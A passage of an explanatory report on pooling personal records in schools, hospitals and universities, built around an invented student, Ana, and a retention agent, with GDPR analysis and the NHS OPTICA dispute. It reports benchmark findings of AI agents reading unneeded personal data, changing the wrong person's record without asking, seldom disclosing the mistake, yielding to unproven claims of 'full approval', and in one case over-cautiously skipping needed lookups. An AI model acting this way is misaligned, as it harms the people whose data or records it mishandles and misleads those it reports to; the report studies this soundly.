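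Earlier trials of school warning systems had mixed results too. In one, about half of 73 schools in the American Midwest adopted such a system. Perdomo and colleagues write that after a year, those schools had slightly less chronic absence but no improvement in suspensions or low grades. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the trial also reduced course failures.

### Why a good prediction may help nobody

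A warning helps someone only if it leads to action that works. *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (2023) gives the example of a student whose grades are likely to fall, who benefits from the forecast only if someone provides tutoring, money or other help. Wisconsin's education department recommended that schools look first at high-risk pupils. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department gave schools no prescriptive guidelines on how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what schools did in response. Nobody can therefore tell from the state's data whether schools failed to act or acted in ways that did not help.

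The extra data may also identify mostly the same people as a simpler indicator. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 first-year students at Ana's university will leave unless someone helps them, and advisers have time to see 100 students. A list based on grades and attendance includes 40 of those who would leave, and a list based on pooled records includes 50. If advising persuades one in ten of them to stay, it keeps four students enrolled with the simple list and five with the pooled one. Making advising twice as effective would keep four more students enrolled with the simple list, without any new data.

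In Wisconsin, Perdomo and colleagues found that a school's size, budget and district demographics identified future dropouts almost as well as the same data combined with each pupil's test scores, absences and disciplinary record. Five schools accounted for one in ten of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that choosing pupils by their school and district would have raised graduation by at least as much as individual scores did. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach also gives officials a clearer idea of what to do, since they can send money or training to a whole school.

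That finding depends on Wisconsin's sharp divisions between rich and poor districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming it holds in a place like New York City. It also can't be applied directly to a single university, because all its students attend the same institution. A similar approach there might start with courses that unusually many students fail.

Researchers have used e-book logs and Wi-Fi connections to predict which students will fail a course. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) argues that a subset of the usual data that is cheap to collect could predict dropout about as well, and could serve as a first check on which students need a closer look. If so, Ana's university should compare forecasts made with and without her Wi-Fi log before it turns the log into an attendance register.

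More data can still help when an institution has few records of its own. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* notes that a small school district may have too few past pupils to train an accurate model and can borrow records from other districts. It adds that machine learning may find patterns that school leaders have missed, but that a simple rule, such as a warning when grades fall below a set level, can also work.

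Advisers' time was scarce in MAAPS, and an AI agent could also do some of the follow-up itself by sending a reminder, finding a tutor or booking an appointment. This would help students who miss a deadline more than those who can't pay their fees. Neither MAAPS nor the Wisconsin study tested automated follow-up, so they provide little evidence on whether it works.

### The dispute over NHS discharge delays

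Some tools pool records to show what is happening now rather than to predict what will happen. A patient well enough to leave hospital may stay because the ward is waiting for medicines, transport or a care package from the local council, and each team may know only its own part. OPTICA, a tool on the NHS Federated Data Platform, combines hospital records with data from local health and social care systems to show what each patient is waiting for, but staff still plan and carry out the discharge. Imperial College Health Partners' *Real-world results with system-wide potential* describes it as a shared, real-time view for hospital and council teams.

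NHS England measures the benefit in delay days, the days patients spend in hospital after doctors have declared them fit to leave. It reports that trusts using OPTICA had fewer delay days on average in the year after adopting the tool than in the year before, with a fall of 13.58 per cent for patients staying more than a week and 15.25 per cent for those staying 21 days or more. NHS England's *Digital technology supporting faster discharge in the North East* reports a larger fall in delay days, 37 per cent, for long-stay patients at one trust, South Tyneside and Sunderland.

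The Health Foundation, an independent health charity, found no such benefit when it compared trusts that used OPTICA with trusts that did not (Dixon, 2026, *Jennifer Dixon to Ed Humpherson*). The two groups had similar levels of delay and similar trends over time. Performance at the OPTICA trusts had been improving gradually before they adopted the tool and continued to improve at about the same rate afterwards. The charity found a marked deterioration at South Tyneside and Sunderland. Dixon, its chief executive, added that staff might still value the tool and that it might bring other benefits.

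The main weakness of NHS England's published figures is that a steady improvement that began before OPTICA would make the year after look better than the year before, even if the tool did nothing. NHS England now accepts that it cannot draw conclusions about cause and effect from before-and-after figures, according to *NHS England Federated Data Platform (FDP)* (2026) by the Office for Statistics Regulation, the official watchdog on public statistics. The same caveat applies to NHS England's claim that hospitals using another of the platform's tools treated 111,589 additional patients in operating theatres.

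NHS England also has an unpublished comparison with other trusts. *NHS data counters claims* (Koopman, 2026) describes an internal report in which delay days among long-stay patients fell by 14.1 to 14.9 per cent at OPTICA trusts and rose by 2.9 to 3.5 per cent elsewhere. For patients whom staff managed directly through the tool, delay days fell by 28 per cent.

| Analysis | Patients | Comparison | Finding |
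|---|---|---|---|
| NHS England, published | Stays of more than 7 days | Same trusts, year before and year after | Delay days down 13.58 per cent |
| Health Foundation | All patients | Trusts with and without OPTICA, over time | No meaningful difference |
| NHS England, unpublished | Long stays | Trusts with and without OPTICA | Down 14.1 to 14.9 per cent with it, up 2.9 to 3.5 per cent without |

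Part of the disagreement is about which patients to count. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Health Foundation analysis* (2026) explains that the charity included patients who stayed less than a week, though OPTICA is not mainly meant for them. If OPTICA helps only patients with long stays, its benefit would look smaller in figures for all patients. It probably would not disappear, though, because patients who stay for weeks can build up more delay days and should account for much of the total.

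The unpublished comparison is better than a before-and-after figure because it allows for changes that affected every hospital. But trusts did not adopt OPTICA at random. A trust already reorganising its discharge team might have adopted the tool sooner, and the reorganisation could account for some of the fall. The 28 per cent figure is even harder to interpret, because the patients staff tracked through OPTICA may have differed from other patients. The Health Foundation calls its study a descriptive analysis, so it does not establish cause either.

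The published evidence doesn't show that OPTICA reduced delays, but it doesn't rule out a benefit for long-stay patients. NHS England has commissioned Imperial College to evaluate the platform independently, with OPTICA as a priority. The results could inform the next purchase, as *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026) reports that ministers will let the current contract run to 2029 and seek new bids from late 2027.

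The evaluation could usefully compare OPTICA with cheaper ways of sharing the same information, such as a daily call between the ward and the council. Individual trusts have had little reason to make this comparison. Cambridge University Hospitals, for example, did not formally appraise other discharge tools before adopting OPTICA, because the national platform was mandatory and included OPTICA at no cost to the trust.

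### Rare cases and false alarms

Supporters of pooling can fairly reply that averages miss the cases that matter most. Different offices can each hold part of a warning about the same student, as happened at Virginia Tech. In a hospital, a slightly raised heart rate on the ward's chart and a slightly abnormal result in the laboratory's system may together be an early sign of a serious infection. If pooling saved the lives of three students in 10,000, it would barely change the graduation rate, so a trial like MAAPS could miss the benefit.

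Software that looks for rare events raises many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 students are heading for a serious crisis. A system catches nine of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, about 500 students. Only about one flag in 56 is correct. On a hospital ward where one patient in 20 is getting worse, nearly half of the same system's flags would be correct, and a nurse could check each one within minutes. The case for pooling a patient's clinical records for her care is therefore much stronger than the case for searching every student's records for signs of trouble.

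If a university searches every student's records, the harm from a false flag depends on how the university responds. A friendly call to a student who turns out to be fine takes a few minutes of her time. If an agent responded to the same flags by blocking registration, it would block about 55 students who were not in crisis for every one who was.

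## What agents read and change when they work through a case

Suppose the retention agent at Ana's university can write to the registrar's database. In mid-November, a nightly check shows that Ana has not opened the pages for her Tuesday seminar in five weeks, so the agent starts working on her case.

A university asks an agent to find out whether a student is likely to leave and to take a suitable step. The agent plans to check her enrolment, attendance and fees, then choose whether to do nothing, email her, alert an adviser or place a hold. It searches for her name, finds a student number and uses it to query the pooled records. The results go into the model's context, the working text that the model processes each time it chooses a step. Anything in the context can affect every later choice in the case.

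The agent decides to place a hold and calls the registrar's hold tool with Ana's student number. From that moment she can't register for the spring. The system logs the calls, and the agent saves a note about her in its memory, which it can search in later cases.

| Step | How unneeded data can enter | How an error can enter or take effect |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A vague goal sets no limit on what is relevant | The model and the adviser may understand "likely to leave" differently |
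| Plan | The plan includes the Wi-Fi log | The plan leaves out a check for approved absences |
| Query | The agent requests Ana's whole profile | The search finds another student |
| Results | The tool returns extra fields that the agent did not request | A wrongly matched record looks like a correct one |
| Choice of action | Facts about her health influence the choice | The model mistakes treatment for loss of interest |
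| Change to the record | The reason given for the hold mentions the hospital | The error becomes an act, because the hold blocks registration |
| Log | The log stores another copy of her data | The log shows the hold but not the mistaken reasoning |
| Memory | The note preserves a fact from the clinic | The wrong conclusion returns in a later case |

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) point out in *Agents That Know Too Much* that agents often hold broader permissions than any single task requires. Those permissions may therefore not stop the agent from opening Ana's clinic calendar, so what it reads depends largely on what the model chooses to request.

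### Reading more than the task needs

Over-acquisition occurs when an agent reads personal data that its task does not require. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 1,182 test cases from 16 fields, including healthcare, education and human resources. In each case, the agent receives an ordinary request, has eight tools and can take up to six steps. Nobody attacks or tricks it.

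Before testing any model, the researchers set the minimum data for each case, including an item only if the task would fail without it. They also made sure the agent could finish the task with only that data. In one case, the agent needs two blood-sugar results. It can request just those two fields, or it can request every field and also receive the patient's national identity number and home address.

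The cases cover seven kinds of over-acquisition, which could look like this at Ana's university:

| Kind of over-acquisition | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant file with an ordinary name | Opening a list of library staff next to the attendance list |
| Irrelevant file with a sensitive name | Opening a file of disciplinary cases while looking for attendance |
| Another format of the requested file | Opening a spreadsheet version of a tutor's report, with added health details |
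| Data from outside the relevant period | Loading two years of attendance when this term's would do |
| Unneeded fields | Requesting Ana's whole profile to check her fees |
| Content marked confidential | Opening a note labelled for counselling staff only |
| Evidence for an unneeded sensitive inference | Reading Wi-Fi connections that place her at the hospital every Tuesday |

The main measure is the content exposure rate. A case counts if at least one listed item of unneeded personal data appears in something a tool returned to the agent:

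content exposure rate = cases in which the agent received an unneeded item ÷ all cases

The rate measures how often agents read too much, but not how much they read, so one unneeded address counts the same as an entire medical file.

All ten agents acquired more information than they needed. The last column of the table shows the rate for the five agents that the researchers retested with a privacy instruction in the prompt.

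| Model | Tasks completed | Content exposure rate | Rate with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.48% | 6.77% | |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.32% | 10.58% | 6.85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.76% | 15.99% | 9.98% |
| Qwen3 14B | 79.53% | 18.36% | |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.70% | 20.56% | 11.77% |
| Qwen3 30B | 79.95% | 21.07% | |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.76% | 27.75% | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.61% | 29.44% | 16.75% |
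| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.03% | 48.22% | 36.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.46% | 51.95% | |

Agents that completed more tasks tended to acquire more information, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 means the two rankings are identical). Among completed tasks alone, exposure rates still ranged from 7.61 to 53.91 per cent, so the pattern is not only due to weaker agents giving up before they had read much. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 with well under half its exposure rate, so a capable agent does not have to read so much.

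Zhang and colleagues describe the effect of the privacy instruction as small. It cut each agent's exposure by 24 to 43 per cent, which is useful, but every agent still acquired more information than it needed in more than half as many cases as before.

### Newer models and clearer limits

Some newer models do much better. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, ran 374,000 trials with 100 synthetic patient records. Many tasks were clinical questions, such as the stage of a patient's kidney disease, that a model could answer without knowing who the patient was. A separate tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers, and its description said to use it only when a task required them.

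On these questions, Claude Opus 4.8 never opened the identifiers. GPT-5.5 opened them in 20.9 per cent of trials when the prompt urged it to gather everything, in 0.5 per cent under an ordinary prompt, and in none when the prompt included a privacy rule. When the prompt did not urge them to gather everything, the other three models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) opened the identifiers in 10.5 to 24.4 per cent of trials.

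These rates come mostly from trials that put some pressure on the model. The three weaker models opened the identifiers in only 0.3 to 1.3 per cent of trials when the user just asked the question, but in 43 to 76 per cent when the user claimed, without evidence, that all tool use had been approved. A university could accidentally create the same pressure if an adviser's standard request includes a statement that the agent has full approval.

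Under one privacy rule, Claude Opus 4.8 was also too cautious, skipping 15.4 per cent of the identifier lookups that other tasks required. Its perfect score on the clinical questions came from avoiding one clearly labelled tool, which is easier than picking the right four columns from a student profile.

*PrivacySkills* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) gave five open-weight models three ways to find a missing fact: ask the user, consult a public page or open a confidential account. Although all three gave the same answer, the models opened the confidential account in 30 per cent of runs on average. When the user was unavailable, the average was 45 per cent, and the rate for the most cautious model rose from 10 to 42 per cent. A retention agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask, so tests with an available user may make it look more careful than it would be in practice.

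In the same experiment, a privacy instruction alone lowered the average only from 30 to 29 per cent. Labels showing each source's intrusiveness lowered it to 23 per cent, and the labels and instruction together lowered it to 15 per cent. The instruction seems to work better when labels identify the sensitive sources.

### Extra data in tool results and tool calls

Sometimes the agent makes a reasonable request and the tool returns too much information. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven OpenAI and Anthropic models on 62 scenarios about a fictional user, Emma. In one scenario, she asks the agent to tell her manager that she is ill. The agent searches her calendar and email, and the results include details of her fertility treatment.

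Inappropriate data appeared in the final message in 24 to 40 per cent of scenarios, but at some stage of the process in 82 to 94 per cent. Most of it came from Emma's own request or from what the tools returned. These rates are not comparable with PrivacyPeek's, because they also count oversharing by the user. They also depend on how violations are detected. For GPT-4.1, a language model judge found violations in 92 per cent of scenarios, while a keyword search found them in 61 per cent.

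If the attendance tool at Ana's university returns her full profile whatever the agent requests, even a better model will receive more data than the task requires. To prevent this, the university would have to change the tool.

Agents also send services sensitive data that they don't need. For example, a weather service needs only the city to give a forecast near a patient's oncologist, but it may receive the name of the cancer centre. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday tasks and examined the data they sent to services such as weather and calendar tools. Between 81 and 88 per cent of calls included unneeded sensitive data, and 36 to 76 per cent still did when the models had explicit privacy instructions. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) are old, and 20 tasks is a small sample.

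The fields in a tool's form can lead agents to make such disclosures. In *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), agents were supposed to leave some profile fields blank. They filled them in during 20 of 30 sessions when they had no visible rule against it, and in 26.7 per cent of sessions under the most explicit rule. If the university's booking tool has a box for "reason for meeting", the retention agent could mention Ana's hospital visits there.

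A low risk of disclosure per run can add up over many runs. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tested 12 agents on 936 tasks, found that leakage increased when agents repeated the tasks. If a nightly run had a 2 per cent chance of disclosing something about Ana, and each night were independent, the chance of at least one disclosure over 30 nights would be about 45 per cent.

### How irrelevant facts can affect the decision

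Collecting more data than a case needs matters even if none of it leaves the system, because the model chooses an action with all of that data in its context. *Reading Too Much into Context* (Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested eight models on everyday organisational choices between a cautious and a less cautious option, then repeated each choice after adding an account of something that had gone well or badly. With accounts of failures added, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the less cautious option less than 1 per cent of the time, down from about 50 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7's rate moved by about 40 percentage points in either direction.

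Some of that movement may be defensible, since a story about failures can be a reason for care. The researchers therefore also tested product choices with a single correct answer. Five open-weight models had to pick the cheapest product that met stated requirements, after reading reviews of features the requirements didn't cover, such as packaging. The reviews more than doubled the probability of a wrong choice. Even criticism of a wrong product made the models more likely to choose it, apparently by drawing attention to it.

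Four of five models still shifted in the expected directions when they received the added text as a tool result, as an agent would. A reminder to read critically reduced the effect of negative accounts by about 37 per cent but not the effect of positive ones.

Models distinguish relevant from irrelevant facts to some extent. In a triage task, *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) found that relevant information had more than twice the effect of irrelevant text for every model except Llama 3.3 70B without reasoning.

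Studies of hiring disagree about whether models' scores vary with candidates' personal characteristics. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports that a model's scores varied with candidates' perceived gender, ethnicity and education. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found no overall effect of names on scores, but did find signs of an effect for particular combinations of model and job.

These experiments give reason to doubt that the retention agent would ignore Ana's hospital visits just because its instructions mention only attendance, although none of them tested an agent deciding on a registration hold with a student's health record in front of it. The visits can't affect the agent's decision if they never enter its context.

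An agent can read a relevant fact and still fail to use it. *PhysicianBench* (2026) describes a run in a test health record system in which Claude Opus 4.6 retrieved the code for a patient's hormone disorder but reasoned about a different form of the disorder and carried the mistake into her documentation. The agent also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never ordered one.

### Changing the wrong record

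Suppose another student has the same full name as Ana, and the registrar's search tool returns only the first match. The agent sees one student and places the hold. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, using 16 types of request, such as cancelling a flight reservation for a named passenger. They kept the request the same and varied what the search showed when two records matched.

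The researchers tested 36 earlier agents, plus Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. The table shows how often agents took the irreversible action without first asking which record the user meant.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents acted | Newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
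| First of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| First of two matches, with a note that more may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| First of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

When the search gave a count, the newest models always opened the second record and never acted, but when it gave no sign of a second record, they acted almost as often as when only one existed. A more careful model can't solve this, because an agent that can read only the same information whether a university has one Ana or two will act equally often in both cases unless it asks first.

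The user's claims also affect whether an agent goes ahead. When the user said a record was empty, such as a folder with no files, and a count showed otherwise, earlier agents that normally acted reliably went ahead in 28 per cent of runs, compared with 67 per cent when the user made no claim. But when the user said that only one record matched and the count showed two, they went ahead more often, in 78 per cent of runs rather than 65. An adviser who adds "she's the only student with that name" could therefore make a mistake more likely.

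A hold is easier to reverse than a cancelled flight, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 earlier agents a tool for undoing the action. Of the 12 that acted despite a count of two records, 11 told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs.

The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated online shop, and 13 earlier agents handled 87 requests. The shop's original lookup returned only the first match. When that match was the wrong customer, agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations and revealed their data in more than 90 per cent. Two of the newest models changed the wrong account in about one conversation in five.

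These figures come from the version in which the user knew their own street address, averaged over which customer came first. Other lookup designs gave different results.

| Lookup | Changed the wrong account | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First match only | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
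| Every match, with addresses partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| No match until the user gives the right street | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Showing every match reduces wrong changes, but the agent then reads a stranger's profile to tell the two people apart and often repeats some of it to the user. Partly hiding the addresses prevents most of this, but the agent tends to reveal a street by asking "Is it Park Avenue or Elm Street?" With the street check, the software compares the address before it returns any account.

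Ana's case is harder than the shop's. She isn't in the conversation to give her address, and an address wouldn't distinguish her from her twin in the earlier example, who would give the same one. The university would do better to start the case with her student number instead of searching by name. But if earlier record matching has linked that number to the wrong clinic or payroll records, the agent will still have the wrong person's data.

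Agents also make simpler mistakes with identifiers. *GRASP* (2026) tries to prevent several errors in a simulated health record system, including requests that leave the patient's identifier blank or fill it in as "unknown". *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) offers one remedy, which blocks every other action until the agent has confirmed exactly one patient.

### How far the tests carry over to real institutions

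Almost all of these experiments use invented people and records. They show that agents collect more data than they need and change the wrong record under certain conditions, but not how often this would happen at a university. PrivacyPeek placed tempting data in every case, while many real cases contain none. The tools in Lee and colleagues' experiment also answered every call, but real systems may refuse some requests. UC San Diego's data agent, for example, checks the user's permissions before fetching anything.

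Other differences could cause agents in real institutions to receive more information they don't need. In that experiment, identifiers and clinical facts came from separate tools, but a doctor's notes about Ana might mention her name, symptoms, family and job in one paragraph. An agent that needs one sentence would receive the whole paragraph.

People can also disagree about what the minimum is. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30 per cent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to an organisation's Microsoft email, calendars and files, had no single smallest set of permissions. To check Ana's attendance, an agent could use either the tutor's register or the learning platform's log, and each reveals things the other does not. Zhang and colleagues recommend that the people responsible for a task, rather than the agent, set its limits with a privacy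 reviewer or data specialist.

The results of the wrong-record experiments apply in part to other settings. The argument about hidden matches applies to any agent, but how much it matters in practice depends on the institution's search tools. Zhao and colleagues surveyed the code of 418 lookup tools. Of the non-benchmark tools that limit their results, about two in five do not indicate that more records exist. But nearly all of these have a limit of at least ten records, so a search for a name shared by two students would show both. A search on a common surname alone is riskier, because it could match 40 students and return only ten.

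Evidence from products already in use is scarcer. *One note in three* (2026) examined three AI scribes, which write notes from recordings of medical consultations. When a recording did not make a patient's name or sex clear, the scribes sometimes filled one in, making about 49 distinct errors this way across 34 consultations. One note called a patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which might have prevented these errors. This is a point in favour of joining some systems.

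### How memory carries data into later cases

Suppose the retention agent saves the note "Ana: at hospital on Tuesdays, engagement falling". In March an adviser asks the agent to suggest students for a demanding summer placement. The agent searches its memory, finds the note and leaves Ana out. By then her treatment may have ended, but nobody has checked the clinic's records since the note was saved.

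Separate notes can also together reveal information that none of them contains alone. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 288 synthetic cases around this problem in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* In one example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and a public directory later explains that the code refers to a counselling programme. Months afterwards, the user asks for a packing list for the appointment, and the agent could mention the counselling.

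Across six memory systems, agents stated the complete sensitive fact in 5.9 to 13.9 per cent of cases, although the task did not need it and they had instructions not to volunteer private facts. The rate was 22.9 per cent when the model received the full history, so selective memory reduced disclosure. These results come from a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, which completed no more than about a fifth of the tasks with any of the memory systems. A stronger model might combine clues more easily, but it might be better at keeping them out of its answer.

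Commercial products have shown related problems. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, gave invented personal details to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The memory users could inspect showed about 20 per cent fewer kinds of personal detail than the products had stored, and all five products still revealed some details after the researchers deleted the memories. These were consumer accounts. A university's contract may give it more control, but the university should still test deletion before relying on it.

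Sharing memory between users or agents can spread the data further. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a shared memory that lets agents learn from other users' tasks, and calls for consent and safeguards against unintended sharing. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a search of pooled memory returned another user's entries. At Ana's university, a shared memory could give the rostering agent a note based on her clinic calendar, even if the agent has no access to the calendar.

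Ordinary access labels may not stop this. According to *Lineage-Aware Memory Governance* (2026), current systems control access to a memory by the entry's labels, such as its owner or sensitivity, and not by the data it came from. The retention agent's note might carry the label "student engagement", with nothing to connect it to the clinic. If the clinic later finds that the Tuesday appointments belonged to Ana's twin, staff can correct the clinic's record but may not know the note exists.

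## When European and British law lets data be reused

The retention agent's note about Ana's Tuesdays began as a record that a clinic kept to treat her. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main European law on whether a university may reuse data like this. Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU.

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. Ana's university is the controller of her course, payroll and Wi-Fi records, and of her clinic records too if the hospital is part of the same legal body. Each set of records keeps its own purposes even if the university holds all five. Under Article 5(1)(b), a controller must collect data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and must not process them further in a way incompatible with those purposes. It must identify each purpose by the time it collects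 the data, and state it clearly.

Processing includes retrieving, consulting and combining data. An agent that looks up Ana's appointments is therefore processing her data, even if it doesn't copy or change anything.

### The compatibility test

A new purpose is not automatically unlawful. The controller can ask for the person's consent, or rely on an EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest. Otherwise it has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors to consider, and the controller may add others:

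- the link between the original purpose and the new one
- the context in which the controller collected the data, especially its relationship with the person
- the nature of the data, especially whether they concern health or criminal convictions
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes)

The law gives these factors no fixed weights. According to Thomas Helbing's *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, the test becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious.

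A Swedish case shows how national law can allow data to be reused. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a staff register compiled for tax inspections, which a party to a civil case wanted as evidence. The EU's Court of Justice treated using the register as evidence as a change of purpose and set conditions under which national law could allow it. Records of Ana's library shifts could become evidence in a similar way.

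The GDPR treats reuse for research, statistics and archiving in the public interest as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies suitable safeguards. A university can rely on this rule when it pools records to report dropout rates by course, but not when it supplies them to the retention agent, because Recital 162, part of the GDPR's explanatory preamble, excludes using statistical results or the data behind them for decisions about particular people. Using the pool to decide on registration holds may therefore be unlawful, even if the pool was built lawfully for reports.

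### The Digi case

The leading EU ruling on copying data within one organisation concerns Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider. After a server failure in April 2018, Digi copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database, then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019, a well-meaning hacker accessed the data of about 322,000 people and told the company. The Hungarian regulator fined Digi 100 million forint (about €248,000) for breaking the rules on what data can be used for and how long it can be kept.

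The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that storing existing data in a new database is "further processing", even within the same company (CJEU, 2022). The reuse must be tested for compatibility with the original purpose only if the purpose has changed. The factors in that test reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the original purpose and the reuse, and the reuse must not depart from what people legitimately expect.

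The Court leaned towards finding the reuse compatible with the data's original purpose. Faults in the subscriber database could disrupt the service customers had paid for, so fixing them was closely linked to the contract. Customers would expect such repairs. Nothing suggested that the data were sensitive, that the copying itself had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, but the Court left the Hungarian court to check this.

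But a compatible purpose did not allow Digi to keep the copy indefinitely. It had to delete the database once it had run the tests and corrected the errors, and forgetting to do so did not excuse it. According to Halász in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the Budapest court found that the copying was compatible but that Digi had stored the copy too long, and the regulator cut the fine to 80 million forint.

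Halász also concludes that meeting even one factor may be enough. That seems too generous, because Article 6(4) requires the controller to take all five into account. If one factor were enough, a university could justify almost any reuse by encrypting the data.

Under the ruling, every copy in a data lake needs a purpose and a deletion date. An overlay platform has fewer copies to delete, but its queries are still subject to the compatibility test, because the CJEU counts any processing after the initial collection as further processing.

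The legal basis for compatible reuse is less clear. Recital 50 says a controller needs no separate legal basis, but the CJEU said in Digi that all processing must satisfy one of the conditions in Article 6(1), such as performing a contract or a public task. A careful university would identify an Article 6(1) condition for the reuse instead of relying on the recital.

### Two new uses for Ana's records

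Suppose the university wants to use Ana's learning-platform log-ins to offer her tutoring, and her clinic visits to plan her library shifts. The five factors favour the first use and weigh against the second, though neither example comes from a decided case.

| Factor | Log-ins, to offer tutoring | Clinic visits, to plan shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close, because the platform delivers her courses and tutoring helps her learn | Almost none, beyond the fact that one institution treats and employs her |
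| Context | She would probably expect tutors to notice that she had stopped opening course pages | She would not expect her clinic to inform her manager |
| Nature of the data | Usually not sensitive, though log-in times could hint at insomnia | Health data |
| Consequences | An offer of help that she can decline | Possibly fewer shifts and less pay |
| Safeguards | Tutors could see a weekly count, which the university deletes after the term | Removing the diagnosis still leaves a weekly hospital visit |
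| Likely result | Compatible | Incompatible |

The first result depends on what the university does with the log-ins. If the retention agent used them to block Ana's registration, the consequences would be much worse, and a student who opens course pages to study would be less likely to expect it. The university therefore has to assess each action as well as each source of data, and approval to offer tutoring does not cover blocking registration.

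Good intentions would not make the second use lawful. The rostering agent might use the clinic's records to avoid giving Ana a shift during her treatment, but the university can do that without them, by asking her when she is free.

### How much data, and when the data concern health

A compatible purpose does not by itself permit reuse of the whole record. Article 5(1)(c), the data minimisation principle, requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. An agent that offers tutoring may need a record that Ana has not opened her seminar's pages for five weeks, but it does not need the exact minute of every log-in.

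Webber, in *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, recommends that before deploying an agent, controllers assess every field it can reach. Her example is a purchasing agent that may need only a supplier's risk score, not entire litigation files. The PrivacyPeek results described earlier support doing this assessment in advance.

The AEPD gives an example of redesigning the query. To find out whether an employee is on the guest list for an event, an agent could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the list and reading everyone's names. Similarly, the retention agent could ask the registrar's system whether Ana has an approved absence and receive only "yes" or "no".

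Article 9 of the GDPR gives health data further protection by prohibiting their processing unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, obligations under employment law, medical care by professionals bound to secrecy, and research with safeguards. The clinic can rely on the exception for medical care. Payroll may need Ana's sick-leave records to meet the university's duties as her employer. Neither exception lets a library manager consult the clinic's calendar to make the rota easier to plan. Even if the purposes were compatible, the university would still need an exception under Article 9.

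Agents kept out of the clinic's system may still use health data in their decisions. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of the British regulator's report on agents, warns that a system may infer health data and use them in a decision even when its stated purpose does not involve health. In Ana's case, an agent could do this with the Wi-Fi log. The ICO expects organisations to assess that risk in advance. They then need a legal ground for the inference and must tell people about it, or they can restrict it with technical measures.

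### Why consent is weak here

A university could ask Ana to consent to sharing her clinic records, but consent counts under the GDPR only if she gives it freely. Under Recital 42, her consent is not free if she cannot refuse or withdraw it without detriment. Under Recital 43, a controller should not rely on consent where there is a clear imbalance of power between it and the person, particularly if the controller is a public authority.

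Ana depends on the university for her degree and her wages. If the library manager asks to see her clinic visits, she may worry that she'll lose shifts if she refuses. The manager may not intend this, but she can't be sure. A consent form signed on enrolment is no better if she can't enrol without signing it.

Consent can work when a person can refuse without being disadvantaged. Suppose the scheduling agent offers to look at Ana's timetable to find a treatment slot. She has a real choice if the clinic will book her by telephone when she says no. The ICO similarly says that valid explicit consent is hard to obtain for agents unless people have a genuine alternative, such as a version of the service that works without sensitive data.

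If Ana withdraws her consent, the university has to stop using her data, including any copies in notes and logs that the agent wrote. The ICO says that agents' complicated data flows are likely to make this harder. If the university cannot find those copies, it should not promise that she can withdraw.

### Joining police databases in Germany

The GDPR's test for reusing data compares the new purpose with the original one. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has identified another danger, that pooled records can reveal things about people that the separate files do not.

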